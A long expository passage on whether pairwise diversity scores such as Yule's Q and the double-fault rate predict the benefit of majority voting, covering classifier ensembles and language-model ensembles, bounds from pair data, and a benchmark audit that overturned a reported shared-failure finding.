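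When there are more than two possible answers, the members can all be wrong and still disagree. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) treats inputs that every member gets wrong as the worst case. It explains that the failure goes unnoticed when the wrong answers are identical, because there is no disagreement to show that something has gone wrong. The all-wrong rate alone doesn't distinguish these failures from those where the wrong answers differ.

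### Larger ensembles

The error rates of individual members and the joint-error rates of pairs leave more unknown as an ensemble grows, and the gap widens quickly. There are $2^n$ patterns of right and wrong among *n* members. Because the probabilities of these patterns add up to 1, it takes $2^n - 1$ numbers to specify them all. The individual and pairwise rates supply *n* + *n*(*n* − 1)/2 of those numbers, which is 6 of 7 for three members, 15 of 31 for five, and 45 of 511 for nine.

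Chen's June 2026 analysis of language-model ensembles includes a short proof that pair data cannot determine *F* for three or more members. (An audit in September 2026 overturned the measurements in that analysis, but the proof does not depend on them.) It compares two ensembles of three:

- In one, nobody is wrong on a quarter of inputs, and exactly two members are wrong on the rest, with each pair equally likely.
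- In the other, all three are wrong on a quarter of inputs, and exactly one member is wrong on the rest, with each member equally likely.

Swapping these same two sets of four objects turned case 21 into case 19. In both ensembles, each member is wrong on half the inputs and any two are wrong together on a quarter, so every pair is statistically independent and both *Q* and the error correlation are zero. But all three members are never wrong together in the first ensemble, while in the second they are on 25% of inputs. A majority vote fails on 75% of inputs in the first and 25% in the second. With three fully independent members, it would fail on 50%. Adding members that err independently of these three extends the proof to ensembles of any larger size.

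Real models are unlikely to produce such a neat pattern, so it is worth asking how much freedom remains under a more natural assumption. Suppose, as in the Eckhardt–Lee model, that members are alike and err independently on any given input. Suppose also that each is wrong on 10% of inputs and that the error correlation is about 0.25, which makes *D* about 3.25% and *Q* about 0.71. Several patterns of difficulty fit these figures:

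| How difficulty varies | All-wrong rate, three members | Vote failure, three members | Vote failure, very many members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31% of inputs have error probability 0.325, the rest zero | 1.1% | 7.6% | 0% |
| Shared bell-curve component | 1.6% | 6.6% | 3.5% |
| Low sun: 10% of inputs have error probability 0.55, the rest 0.05 | 1.7% | 6.4% | 10.0% |
| 2.7% of inputs defeat every member, the rest have error probability 0.075 | 2.7% | 4.3% | 2.7% |

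For three members, the assumption narrows the vote's failure rate to between 4.3% and 7.6%, a range about half as wide as that from *D* to 3*D*. For very large ensembles, the same pair data are compatible with a vote that never fails and with one that fails as often as a single member. The ensemble with many moderately hard inputs is the worst of the four when each has three members, but the best when each has very many, because its members are each still right more often than wrong on every input.

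### What pair data can still bound

Pairs do put an upper limit on vote failure at every size. If a vote among an odd number *n* of members fails, at least (*n* + 1)/2 of them are wrong. That many members form (*n*² − 1)/8 pairs, out of *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs in the whole ensemble. Each failed vote therefore makes at least a share (*n* + 1)/4*n* of the pairs wrong together, and so

$$\text{vote failure} \le \frac{4n}{n+1}\,D$$

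The multiple is 3 for three members and 3.6 for nine, and it approaches 4 as members are added. *Second Order PAC-Bayesian Bounds for the Weighted Majority Vote* (Masegosa, Lorenzen and colleagues, 2020) proves a similar limit of four times *J*, the probability that two members drawn at random, possibly the same one twice, are both wrong. That limit also covers unequal weights and more than two possible answers.

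A sharper limit, which Masegosa and colleagues trace to earlier work, also uses the mean error rate *q*. The mean and *J* together determine how widely the share of wrong votes varies around its average, and a standard inequality then limits how often that share can reach one half. For *q* below one half,

$$\text{vote failure} \le \frac{J - q^2}{J - q + \tfrac{1}{4}}$$

For the very large ensembles in the last table, *J* is practically equal to *D*, the simple limit is 13%, and the sharper limit is 12.3%. Neither limit is far above the low-sun ensemble's 10% failure rate, but the same limits apply to the ensemble that never fails.

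For real language models, such limits can be too loose to be useful. The nine judges that Kohli tested had a *D* of about 19%. The formula for nine members gives an upper limit of about 69% on the panel's failure rate, but the panel failed on 28% of sentence pairs.

With five or more members, *D* can be positive even if the vote never fails. For example, if exactly two of five members are wrong on each input, and every pair is wrong together equally often, *D* is 10% and the vote is always right.

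Joint errors can still help an engineer choose weights. When Masegosa and colleagues weighted the decision trees in a random forest by minimizing their limit based on *J*, accuracy on new data typically did not suffer. Minimizing a limit based only on individual error rates typically made the forest worse, because it put most of the weight on a few top trees.

### A ceiling for any rule that picks a member's answer

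The all-wrong rate also matters for systems that don't take a majority vote. A rule that returns one member's answer must be wrong when every member is wrong, so its accuracy is at most 1 − *F*. *When Every Model Is Wrong at Once, No Ensemble Can Win* (2026), the updated web page for Chen's analysis, applies this ceiling to weighted votes and to routers, which pick a model for each question. The ceiling also applies to cascades, which pass some questions from one model to another, and to debates that end with one member's answer. A system that writes a new answer, perhaps by combining correct steps from several flawed solutions, can exceed the ceiling.

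Perfect selection could improve on the best single member by at most that member's error rate minus *F*. An engineer can estimate this before building anything by running the models on a labelled test set and counting the questions that all of them miss.

The ceiling does not show whether any practical rule can reach it. In case 14, the ceiling is 80%, and the majority vote reaches it. In case 21, the ceiling is 100%, but the majority vote gets only 40%. A rule that always sided with the lone dissenter would get 100% in case 21 but only 20% in case 14, although the two cases have identical pair tables.

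For the 15 language models that answered questions on Colombian law, the ceiling is 98.4%, far above the accuracy of either the best model or the majority vote. Manrique and colleagues conclude that no rule for combining the answers can recover the difference without supervision. The majority vote's poor result doesn't establish that for other rules, but it does show that knowing *F* is not enough, because someone still has to find out which model to trust on each question.

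### Extrapolating from pairs to many models

An engineer might fit a statistical model to the pairs and calculate *F* from it, instead of counting the inputs that every member gets wrong. Chen showed that a bell-curve model with a shared component is inaccurate if a common cause makes every member fail at once, and that its error grows with the number of members.

In the earlier example of a covered camera lens, a single member is wrong on 5.95% of inputs, and any two are wrong together on 1.25%. A bell-curve model with a latent correlation of about 0.41 reproduces both figures exactly, but not what happens with more members:

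| Members | True all-wrong rate | Bell-curve model | True rate ÷ model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.25% | 1.25% | 1 |
| 3 | 1.01% | 0.43% | 2.3 |
| 5 | 1.00% | 0.10% | 10 |
| 7 | 1.00% | 0.04% | 25 |
| 9 | 1.00% | 0.02% | 52 |

The bell-curve model gives each member some chance of being right on every input, however hard, so the predicted all-wrong rate tends to zero as members are added. The true rate never falls below 1%, because the lens is covered on 1% of inputs. The ratio of the true rate to the predicted rate therefore grows without limit.

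The model overestimates the failure rate of a majority vote among three members. It has the right *D* but too small an *F*, so the formula 3*D* − 2*F* gives 2.9%, when the true rate is 1.7%. A model can therefore overestimate how often the vote fails while underestimating how often all members fail together.

### The seventeen questions that every model failed

Chen's June 2026 analysis seemed to find such a common cause in current language models. It reported that 67 models from 21 providers all failed the same 17 of 330 questions from MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. These questions made up the 5.2% that the bell-curve model could not explain, and the discrepancy grew with the number of models.

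The finding that all 67 models failed the same 17 questions was wrong. The September 2026 update of *When Every Model Is Wrong at Once, No Ensemble Can Win* reports that an audit traced all 17 to errors in the evaluation. Sixteen had grading defects, such as the reference answers "x=5" and "864 inches²", which no response could match. On the remaining question, an answer had been cut off. After the corrections, each of the 330 questions was answered correctly by at least one model.

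The ceiling and the proof about pair data still hold because they are mathematical results. But the June measurements no longer support the claim that joint failures of language models have a heavier tail than a bell-curve model allows. The average correlations of 0.53 and 0.78 for the same 67 models are also unreliable, because they came from the June grading.

Other benchmarks changed in the same way. After the audit, there is no question that every model fails on MATH-Hard, AIME (a school mathematics competition), GPQA (graduate-level science) or a set of competitive programming problems. The one remaining case is on MMLU-Pro, where all the models failed 1 of 124 questions when asked for a direct answer. Raters working blind judged that question ambiguous.

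Chen also reported that every model failed the same 10 of 79 GPQA questions once the answer options were removed, which suggested that open-ended questions expose shared blind spots. But most of those 10 could not be answered without their options. Among the 54 questions that make sense without options, there are none that every model fails under the standard grading, in which five language models judge each answer. There are four if all five judges must accept an answer for it to count as right.

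In a sense, the June analysis had detected a real common cause, but that cause was errors in the answer key. Pair statistics can't be used to distinguish these from errors the models share. Suppose two models err independently on 5% of properly graded questions, and 16 of 330 questions have reference answers that no response can match. Those 16 questions, fewer than 5% of the total, would raise the models' recorded error correlation from 0 to 0.48 and *Q* from 0 to 0.91.

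Grading defects are especially common among questions that every model gets wrong, and more so in larger ensembles. Suppose ten of 1,000 questions have unusable reference answers, and each model errs independently on 20% of the rest. Three models will all fail about eight of the sound questions, so defective questions make up a little over half of those marked wrong for all three. Nine models will almost never all fail a sound question, but all nine will still be marked wrong on the ten defective ones. Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs* describes several common benchmark flaws, including wrong labels, ambiguous questions, and formatting errors that cause correct answers to be marked wrong.

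Anyone who reports an all-wrong rate should therefore read every question that all the models got wrong. There are usually few of them, and in Chen's case reading 17 questions would have changed the main empirical result. The 51 sentence pairs that all nine of Kohli's judges got wrong should also be read, since human annotators disagreed about many of them too.

Even when at least one model answers each of 330 questions correctly, the true rate at which all models fail together could still be as high as 0.9% at 95% confidence. Showing that this rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 representative questions with no such failure. The possible benefit of combining the models is also uncertain. The best model on MATH-500 answers 98.8% of questions correctly, so always choosing a correct answer when any model gives one would add 1.2 percentage points in this sample. However, the data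 can't rule out a gain as large as 4.8 points.

Another limitation of reading only the all-wrong questions is that it can lower the estimate of *F* but never raise it. If the answer key contains the same mistake that all the models make, their answers are marked right and the question isn't reviewed. To find these cases, someone has to check a sample of the questions that every model supposedly got right.

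## Do diversity scores predict whether voting helps?

Ensembles with identical pairwise diversity scores can fail at very different rates, but the scores could still be good predictors if such cases are rare in practice. To test this, researchers build many ensembles and compare each one's diversity score with the benefit of voting. They usually measure that benefit as the *gain*, the accuracy of the vote minus that of the best single member. Most studies report a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two quantities put the ensembles in the same order, −1 if they put them in opposite orders, and near 0 if the orders are unrelated.

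### Ten measures in four experiments

Kuncheva and Whitaker tested all ten of their measures in four experiments, starting with artificial ensembles and moving on to trained ones.

For the first, a computer program generated right-or-wrong records on 1,000 objects for ensembles of three, five or nine members. All members were about 60% accurate in some runs and about 70% in others, and every pair in an ensemble had roughly the same *Q*. Kuncheva and Whitaker then picked ensembles so that *Q* covered its achievable range evenly. A lower *Q* almost always went with a larger gain. For every measure and setting, the rank correlation between diversity and gain was between 0.937 and 0.992 in absolute value.

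The second experiment listed all 563 ways in which three classifiers can each get 18 of 30 objects right. The classifiers are still equally accurate, but one pair can now be far more alike than another. The rank correlation with the vote's accuracy weakened to −0.51 for *Q* and to 0.52, in absolute value, for eight other measures. The correlation was stronger, at 0.74, for coincident failure diversity, which uses more than pairwise data.

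For the third, Kuncheva and Whitaker used real data on 569 breast masses, each benign or malignant. They divided ten measurements of each mass among three classifiers, trying every possible 4-4-2 and 4-3-3 split. With two kinds of classifier, this produced 14,700 ensembles. The rank correlation between *Q* and the gain from majority voting was −0.17. The best of the ten measures, again coincident failure diversity, reached 0.38. For two measures, the correlation had the wrong sign. It was +0.18 for the double-fault rate *D*, so ensembles whose members were wrong together more often tended to gain slightly more from voting.

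The last experiment used ensembles of nine classifiers on two other datasets, one of speech sounds and one of artificial points. Some ensembles were built by bagging, which trains each member on a different random resample of the training data. Others used classifiers with random coefficients that did at least slightly better than always guessing the most common class. Across 500 random splits of each dataset, the average correlation between diversity and accuracy ranged from 0.08 to 0.30.

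| Experiment | Members' accuracy | Dependence between pairs | Size of the rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated records | equal | equal | 0.94–0.99 |
| Enumerated records | equal | unequal | 0.51–0.74 |
| Breast-mass classifiers | unrestricted | unrestricted | 0.17–0.38 |
| Bagging and random classifiers | unrestricted | unrestricted | 0.08–0.30 on average |

The last row includes a correlation of −0.95 between *D* and the majority vote's accuracy, for bagged neural networks on the speech data. This doesn't show that *D* predicts the gain from voting, because *D* rises when members make more mistakes of any kind. A low *D* can therefore identify an accurate ensemble even if voting didn't improve it.

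### Why were the simulated ensembles so predictable?

For three members, the vote fails at a rate of 3*D* − 2*F*, where *F* is the all-wrong rate. If *B* is the accuracy of the best member, then

$$\text{gain} = (1-B) - 3D + 2F$$

A pairwise score predicts the gain well if *D* varies a lot and the other two terms stay constant or change with it. In the simulation, *B* was nearly constant. For three members that are wrong 40% of the time, *D* rises from 10% to 40% as *Q* goes from −0.5 to 1, a much wider range than real classifiers are likely to show.

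Equal accuracy and equal dependence don't explain the result by themselves. The three small ensembles that get eight, six and four objects out of ten right also have equally accurate members and a *Q* of 1/3 for every pair. If the simulation had included the full range of such cases, the correlations could not have been above 0.93. The program must also have given similar all-wrong rates to ensembles with the same *Q*. Kuncheva and Whitaker left the description of its algorithm to another paper, and a different program might have produced much weaker correlations. They also warned that if they had generated records at random, *Q* would have clustered around zero and the link might not have appeared.

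In the breast-mass data, the gains were small. Half the masses were used for testing, so each one counted for 0.35 percentage points of accuracy, and ensembles often differed by only a few masses. With gains this small, differences in *B* and *F* can easily outweigh differences in *D*. They probably also explain the wrong sign. Weak classifiers are wrong together more often, but the vote has more room to improve on the best member when that member is weak.

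Kuncheva and Whitaker still accepted the general argument for diverse members, but they thought the problem of measuring diversity was unsolved. They also suggested that boosting, which trains each new member with more weight on the examples its predecessors got wrong, might show a clearer relationship because it produces a wider range of diversity.

### Filling the gap with an assumption

The best evidence on the other side comes from *A Diversity-aware Model for Majority Vote Ensemble Accuracy* (Lim and Durrant, 2020). In its experiments, the members' average accuracy and average error correlation together clearly predicted the accuracy of the vote. The paper did not test whether a diversity score alone correlates with the gain from voting.

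Their model is the Pólya–Eggenberger distribution, which describes draws from an urn. Each draw is one member's vote on the same input. For example, the urn might start with 27 black balls, for right votes, and 3 white ones, for wrong votes. After each draw, the ball goes back with ten more of the same colour. The first member is wrong with probability 3/30, or 10%. If it is wrong, the urn then holds 13 white balls out of 40, so the second is wrong with probability 32.5%. If both are wrong, the third is wrong with probability 23/50, or 46%.

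In general, let *p* be the initial share of black balls and *ψ* the number of balls added per draw as a fraction of the initial total. The correlation between any two votes is then *ψ*/(1 + *ψ*). To fit the model, Lim and Durrant measured the average error correlation *r* and set

$$\psi = \frac{r}{1-r}$$

The urn in the example has *ψ* = 1/3 and *r* = 0.25, the same accuracy and correlation as the low-sun classifiers.

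The 46% figure depends on the urn assumption. The members' accuracy and the pair data determine the first two probabilities, 10% and 32.5%, but not the third, which is the chance that a third member is wrong when two already are. That chance ranges from 33% to 84% across the four patterns of difficulty that fit the same pair data. Using the urn means assuming one value in that range, and one value for every larger group of members.

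For positive correlations, the urn is equivalent to the Eckhardt–Lee picture with one addition: across inputs, the probability of a right vote follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Lim and Durrant's model therefore assumes that members are equally accurate and that difficulty has this particular shape. If the shape is wrong, the forecast can be wrong, especially for large ensembles:

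| Vote failure | Three members: model | Three members: true | Very many: model | Very many: true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-sun frames | 6.8% | 6.4% | 3.4% | 10.0% |
| Covered lens | 2.9% | 1.7% | 0.5% | 1.0% |

The beta shape also means that, if the average member is right more than half the time, inputs that members get right with probability 0.6, say, are always more common than inputs they get right with probability 0.4. New members therefore always help more on the first kind of input than they hurt on the second. So the model predicts that a larger ensemble is better, whatever the correlation, and it cannot represent an ensemble that gets worse after five members, as the low-sun ensemble does.

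The assumption held up well on real data. Lim and Durrant trained 100 classifiers at a time on six two-class problems, including handwritten sevens and nines, film reviews, and music versus speech. They used several learning methods and gave each classifier a random selection or mixture of the input features. They fitted the model on half the test data and compared its forecasts with the vote's accuracy on the other half. In 73 of 81 combinations of problem, method and number of features, the forecasts were off by at most 3 percentage points at every ensemble size, and the largest error in any combination was 4.6 points. All eight exceptions used the smallest number of features tried for that problem. In several of them, accuracy didn't rise steadily with the size of the ensemble, which can't happen under the model.

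Yule's *Q* did worse in the same role. Lim and Durrant substituted it for the correlation in the formula and found that it overestimated how much members agree. That isn't surprising, since *Q* is usually much larger than the correlation. Someone who knows the error rates can convert *Q* into the correlation before using the formula.

These results don't really contradict those of Kuncheva and Whitaker. Lim and Durrant predicted the accuracy of the vote, and one of their two inputs was the members' average accuracy, which already accounts for much of it. Their members were also nearly equal in accuracy (in the experiments with artificial data, the standard deviation was about 1.2 points), so the best member was close to the average. A prediction error of two or three points is small when voting raises accuracy by ten, but it is too large to rank ensembles whose gains differ by one point,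 or to certify a failure rate below 1%. Their model is most useful for predicting how accurate the vote would be with more members of the same kind, such as twice as many, because the labelled data needed to fit it are already enough to measure the accuracy of the existing members' vote.

### Language models and the problem of unequal accuracy

Engineers who combine language models rarely have interchangeable members. Kim, whose audit showed that one common diversity score is almost an error rate in disguise, also measured how often a vote of three language models beats the best of the three. The audit covers every possible trio from three pools of models:

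- 30 models on 453 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test
- 22 models on 400 questions from TruthfulQA, which targets popular misconceptions
- 20 models on 578 questions from MuSiQue, where the answer has to be pieced together from several paragraphs

The vote beat the best member in 404 of 4,060 trios on MMLU-Pro, 72 of 1,540 on TruthfulQA and 7 of 1,140 on MuSiQue. On average, it scored 3.7, 2.7 and 7.1 percentage points below the best member, respectively. In every trio, another member correctly answered at least one question that the best member got wrong. But the other two members overturned the best member's correct answers about three to four times as often as they corrected its wrong ones.

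Kim found that trios that disagreed more tended to gain less from voting. The rank correlation between disagreement and gain was −0.69 on MMLU-Pro, −0.62 on TruthfulQA and −0.59 on MuSiQue. In Kuncheva and Whitaker's breast-mass ensembles it was +0.33, so the relationship between diversity and gain can change sign from one pool of models to another.

An example with independent errors shows how this can happen. Three models that are each right 85% of the time disagree, pair by pair, on about 26% of questions, and their vote is right 93.9% of the time, a gain of almost nine points. Replacing two of them with models that are right only 60% of the time raises average disagreement to 45% but lowers the vote's accuracy to 76.8%, eight points below the best member. *Q* is zero for every pair in both trios. Disagreement rose and the gain fell only because the new models are less accurate. Statisticians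 call this confounding, where a third quantity, here accuracy, affects both quantities being compared.

Dividing disagreement by the average error rate helps, because a large amount of disagreement can still be small relative to the errors. The ratio is 1.7 for the first trio and 1.4 for the second, which puts them in the right order. *When are ensembles really effective?* (2023) proves that, for ensembles meeting a certain competence condition, voting cannot improve much on the average member when this ratio is small.

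To control for the confounding, Kim ranked the trios by gain and by diversity, removed from both rankings whatever the accuracies of the best and the average member could explain, and correlated what was left. A stricter version removed whatever all three members' accuracies could explain.

| Rank correlation with gain | MMLU-Pro | TruthfulQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement, uncontrolled | −0.69 | −0.62 | −0.59 |
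| Disagreement, controlling for best and mean accuracy | 0.29 | 0.25 | −0.13 |
| *D*, uncontrolled | −0.48 | −0.30 | −0.18 |
| *D*, controlling for best and mean accuracy | −0.40 | −0.52 | −0.18 |
| *D*, controlling for all three accuracies | −0.28 | −0.20 | −0.07 |

With accuracy held fixed, trios whose members are wrong together less often tend to gain more from voting, at least on the two multiple-choice tests. On MuSiQue, the range of estimates from random subsets of the models includes zero. The strictest estimate for TruthfulQA is also sensitive to how Kim extracted answers from the models' responses.

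Even the clear results are less impressive than they look, because *D* enters the formula for the gain with a factor of −3. Once *B* is fixed, a negative correlation follows largely from the formula, and only its size is informative about the models.

A better test is whether a diversity score improves forecasts of the gain from voting on new questions. Kim randomly split each set of questions in half, fitted a linear model on one half, and used it to predict each trio's gain on the other, repeating this 20 times. With only the accuracies of the best and the average member, the linear model explained 54%, 39% and 59% of the variation in gain on the three benchmarks. Adding *D* raised these figures by 2.3, 5.4 and 0.9 percentage points. But when the linear model had all three members' accuracies, adding *D* made its forecasts for these trios slightly worse on every benchmark. Four other diversity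 measures did no better.

The rates of 9.95%, 4.68% and 0.61% cover every possible trio, including many that nobody would build. The models' accuracy on the full set of MMLU-Pro questions ranged from 49% for GPT-4o mini to 85% for Qwen3.6 Plus. The rates would probably be higher among models of similar accuracy, and Kim recommends looking for complementary errors only among such models. The trios also overlap heavily, so 4,060 of them provide far less information than 4,060 separate experiments would.

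The results also depend on which questions are included. Kim kept only questions that every model in the pool answered in a readable form, and these were easier than the excluded ones by about 19 percentage points on the multiple-choice tests and 30 on MuSiQue. Scoring each MMLU-Pro trio on all the questions its own three members had answered lowered the share of trios that beat their best member from 9.95% to 7.78%. Kim withdrew an earlier TruthfulQA analysis, which had listed the correct option first on every question, and collected new answers in November 2026.

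Marjanović, Xu and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Mo' Models, Mo' Problems* by comparing eight ways of choosing which models to combine for difficult science questions, including by size, accuracy and diversity of answers. Adding models to the pool often made the combined system perform worse than its best model. Choosing all the models from one family did best relative to a single model, contrary to the usual advice to mix providers.

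### Scores that allow for accuracy

Some recent scores do predict the benefit of combining models, and they all take accuracy into account in some way. Ali (2026), in *Quantifying Diversity of Thought*, had ten open models answer graduate-level science questions many times over and pooled the answers of each pair in a weighted vote. The ordinary error correlation explained at most 9% of the variation in gain over the stronger model. Dividing that correlation by the largest value that the two models' accuracies permit gave a score that explained 67% on the main dataset. (For positively correlated errors, this is the same as Cole's coefficient.)

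The adjustment matters because unequal accuracy keeps the ordinary correlation low, much as unequal totals did in the smallpox data. If one model answers 90% of questions correctly and another answers 60% correctly, all of which the first also gets right, the second can never correct the first. The correlation between their errors is only 0.41, but the adjusted score is 1, its maximum.

Ali's best formula for predicting the gain from voting combined the adjusted correlation, the gap between the two models' accuracies, and their average accuracy. Ali fitted it on one dataset and applied it unchanged to two others. The rank correlation between predicted and actual gain was 0.84 on digital-forensics tasks and 0.51 on another science test. This is encouraging, but the evidence comes from weighted votes between two models that each answer repeatedly. If each model had one equal vote, any disagreement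 would be a tie, so the weaker model could never overrule the stronger.

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Ross Tieman and Evan Markou propose a score that, unlike those discussed so far, doesn't require labelled test questions. Compression software shortens text by exploiting repeated patterns, so if two models write in similar ways, their answers take fewer bytes when compressed together than separately. To remove the effects of length and choice of characters, they repeated the comparison with the bytes of each answer in random order and subtracted the result predicted from the scrambled texts.

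They calculated this score for 38 models from their answers to 100 open-ended chat prompts and compared it with how often each pair of models gave the same wrong answer on ten unrelated benchmarks. After controlling for the models' accuracy and how similar their answers were in meaning, the rank correlation averaged −0.22 and was negative on all ten benchmarks. So models that write differently share somewhat fewer mistakes. With two stronger methods of comparing meaning, the correlation shrank to −0.13 and −0.11.

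To test whether this helps a vote, they ranked all 501,942 possible five-model ensembles by the score, took the 200 most diverse, and compared them with ensembles whose members were about as accurate. An ensemble gave an answer only if at least three members agreed on it.

| Per 100 questions | 200 most diverse ensembles | Ensembles of similar accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 72.4 | 71.6 |
| Wrong | 11.4 | 12.7 |
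| No majority | 16.1 | 15.7 |

The diverse ensembles gave about 10% fewer wrong answers (95% interval: 0.35 to 2.17 fewer per 100 questions). The reduction appeared on every benchmark, but a third of it came from one very hard test, Humanity's Last Exam, where the diverse ensembles also left more questions unanswered and got fewer right. The diversity score was calculated from ordinary chat and the mistakes were counted on exams, so this is a real prediction rather than a correlation between two numbers calculated from the same answers. But both came from the same 38 models, so it is not yet known whether the score works for new models.

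The study also shows how easily the effect of accuracy can be mistaken for the effect of diversity. After matching, the diverse ensembles' members were still very slightly more accurate than the others. Correcting for this difference cut the diverse ensembles' advantage from 1.95 to 0.84 correct answers per 100 questions, so the difference accounted for more than half of the apparent benefit.

### Is the best member the right comparison?

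Most of these studies judge a vote against its best member, which assumes that someone could have known which member that was. Against the average member, the same votes look much better:

| Correct answers | Average member | Vote | Best member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 models on Colombian law | 74.6% | 84.3% | 90.5% |
| Nine judges on sentence pairs | 67.5% | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Tieman and Markou's 200 ensembles | 65.5% | 78.1% | 84.7% |

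(In the last row, the most common answer wins even without a majority, and the best member is the one that did best on a separate half of the questions.)

In the Colombian-law study by Manrique and colleagues, the 15 models' accuracies ranged from 57.7% for Command R to 90.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The majority vote beat all but four of them, so someone picking a model at random would have had a four in 15 chance of doing better than the vote.

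But few people have to choose a model blindly, since anyone with labelled questions can test the models first. Gemini's lead over each of the other 14 models was statistically significant on the study's 305 questions, while the next three, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.4 and GLM 5.2, were too close to rank. All three were more accurate than the vote of all 15 models, so any of the top four would have been a better choice than voting.

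This holds more generally, because models with similar accuracy are hard to tell apart, but choosing the worse one reduces accuracy only slightly. Suppose one model is right on 85% of questions and another on 82%, and exactly one of them is right on 15% of questions. In a trial with 200 questions, the worse model scores higher about one time in seven. Choosing it reduces accuracy by three percentage points, so the average loss across all trials is about 0.4 points. A model that is ten points worse would almost never win the trial.

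Kim's data allow a direct check. For each trio, Kim chose the best member on a random half of the questions, which left between 200 and 289 questions for the trial, and compared it with the vote on the other half. The chosen member turned out not to be the most accurate one in 13–16% of cases. Against this more realistic opponent, the vote won more often:

| Share of trios in which the vote wins | MMLU-Pro | TruthfulQA | MuSiQue |
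|---|---|---|---|
| Best member known | 9.95% | 4.68% | 0.61% |
| Best member chosen in a trial | 16.15% | 12.81% | 3.42% |

The vote won more often only because it was sometimes compared with the second-best model instead of the best, and it still lost or tied in more than four out of five trios. Uncertainty about which model is best therefore explains only a small part of voting's poor record in these pools.

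The average member is a fairer comparison when there are no labelled questions for the task, as is often the case with new uses, but results from a related task can still be a good guide. Manrique and colleagues also had the models write free-text answers to 737 other legal questions. The models ranked almost the same by correctness as they had on the multiple-choice questions, with a rank correlation of 0.94. GPT-5.4 overtook Gemini for first place, but only by 0.451 to 0.447 on a scale from 0 to 1, so choosing Gemini based on the multiple-choice results would have lowered the score by just 0.004. Both types of question were about the same country's law, however, and a bigger change of task could reorder the models.

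## What cut-off on Q can be justified?

Once the members' accuracies are known, diversity scores add little information about the gain from voting, but researchers still use them to decide which models may join an ensemble. This requires a cut-off beyond which models count as too similar. Some researchers use a fixed number, some derive it from their pool of models, and a few have looked for values that guarantee a benefit.

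### Fixed numbers

Two papers interpreted similar values of *Q* in opposite ways. *Relationship between Diversity and Perfomance of Multiple Classifiers for Decision Support* (2008) paired 21 classifiers with each other, found values of 0.88 to 0.91, and concluded that their outcomes were highly correlated. *A new ensemble heart attack diagnosis (EHAD) model using artificial intelligence techniques* reported values of 0.81, 0.81 and 0.94 for three classifiers and treated them as a sign of complementary behaviour that justifies a majority vote.

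Researchers also disagree about which value of *Q* indicates the most diversity. The 2008 paper and *Hybrid feature-selection and diversity-guided stacking framework for interpretable ensemble learning* (Mohtasham, Hashemi Nazari and colleagues, 2026), which predicted deaths among COVID-19 patients, both treat zero as the most diverse value. By that standard, two models with a *Q* of −0.5 are less diverse than two with a *Q* of 0.1, even though models with a negative *Q* share fewer mistakes than independent models would.

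Mohtasham and colleagues also applied a fixed cut-off to a different quantity, the correlation between two models' predictions. When it was above 0.75, they removed the less accurate model. But accurate models have to make similar predictions, so their predictions can be highly correlated even when their errors are independent. Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions, half of which have the answer yes, and each model is right 95% of the time with independent errors. They give the same answer to 90.5% of the questions, so their predictions have a correlation of 0.81 and the rule would discard one of them.

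### Cut-offs taken from the pool

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Ensemble Accuracy by Revisiting Ensemble Diversity Metrics*, tested a common rule that keeps every ensemble whose score is better than the mean. Ten image classifiers can form 1,013 ensembles of two to ten members. On ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, the mean of *Q* as a cut-off kept 483 of them. Their accuracy ranged from 61.4% to 80.5%, so the worst was about ten percentage points less accurate than the average single classifier. (These ensembles averaged the classifiers' probabilities instead of counting votes.)

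Using the mean of *Q* as the cut-off can rank ensembles, but it can't show that any of them is good enough. Adding a few near-copies to the pool raises the mean, so ensembles that used to fail the test pass without having changed.

The scores themselves also depend on the pool. Wu and colleagues calculated diversity only on inputs that at least one model in the pool got wrong, as did the earlier software described in *Promoting High Diversity Ensemble Learning with EnsembleBench* (2020). Leaving out the inputs that every model gets right lowers *Q*. Classifiers A and B from the earlier example have a *Q* of 0.85 on 10,000 inputs. If every model in the pool gets 9,000 of these right and we discard them, A and B are both right on 810 of the remaining inputs, both wrong on 10, and each wrong alone on 90. Their *Q* is then 0, because 810 × 10 equals 90 × 90. A cut-off based on one kind of test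 set therefore can't be used on the other.

Wu and colleagues proposed a replacement for the mean. Their method compares only ensembles of the same size, and calculates diversity on the mistakes of one member at a time, called the focal model. A clustering algorithm then divides the ensembles into two groups, one with high diversity and high accuracy and one with low diversity and low accuracy. The cut-off is the lowest score in the worse group or the mean, whichever is stricter. With *Q* as the score, the results were very different on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures:

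| | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ensembles kept, out of 1,013 | 127 | 42 |
| Their accuracy | 74.5–80.5% | 94.4–96.7% |
| At least as accurate as their best member | 94% | 21% |
| At least as accurate as the best model in the pool | 85% | 5% |

The new method removed the worst ensembles on ImageNet. But it changed the test inputs and the comparison groups as well as the cut-off, so clustering may not be the reason. On CIFAR-10, where the models were more accurate, four out of five ensembles it kept were worse than their own best member.

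A more basic problem is that clustering uses the accuracy of every ensemble as an input. Anyone who has measured those accuracies can simply choose the most accurate ensemble.

The cut-offs also depended on arbitrary choices. In their supplement, Wu and colleagues used three methods to set a cut-off for the same four-member ensembles, with a score based on generalized diversity. The cut-off was 0.761 with their preferred clustering algorithm, 0.769 with the mean and 0.790 with another clustering algorithm. The choice of focal model also changed whether one five-member ensemble passed. It failed with one member as the focal model, scoring 0.884 against a cut-off of 0.882, and passed with another, scoring 0.857 against a cut-off of 0.858.

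Diversity scores may be more useful for ruling out ensembles than for choosing them. *Deep Neural Network Ensembles against Deception* (2019) reports that high kappa can help identify bad ensembles, but that low kappa does not ensure the best accuracy. *Which Models Work Well Together?* (2026) examines when the benefit of having different members in a team of language models makes up for their lower quality. On that approach, the acceptable amount of similarity depends on how good the models are.

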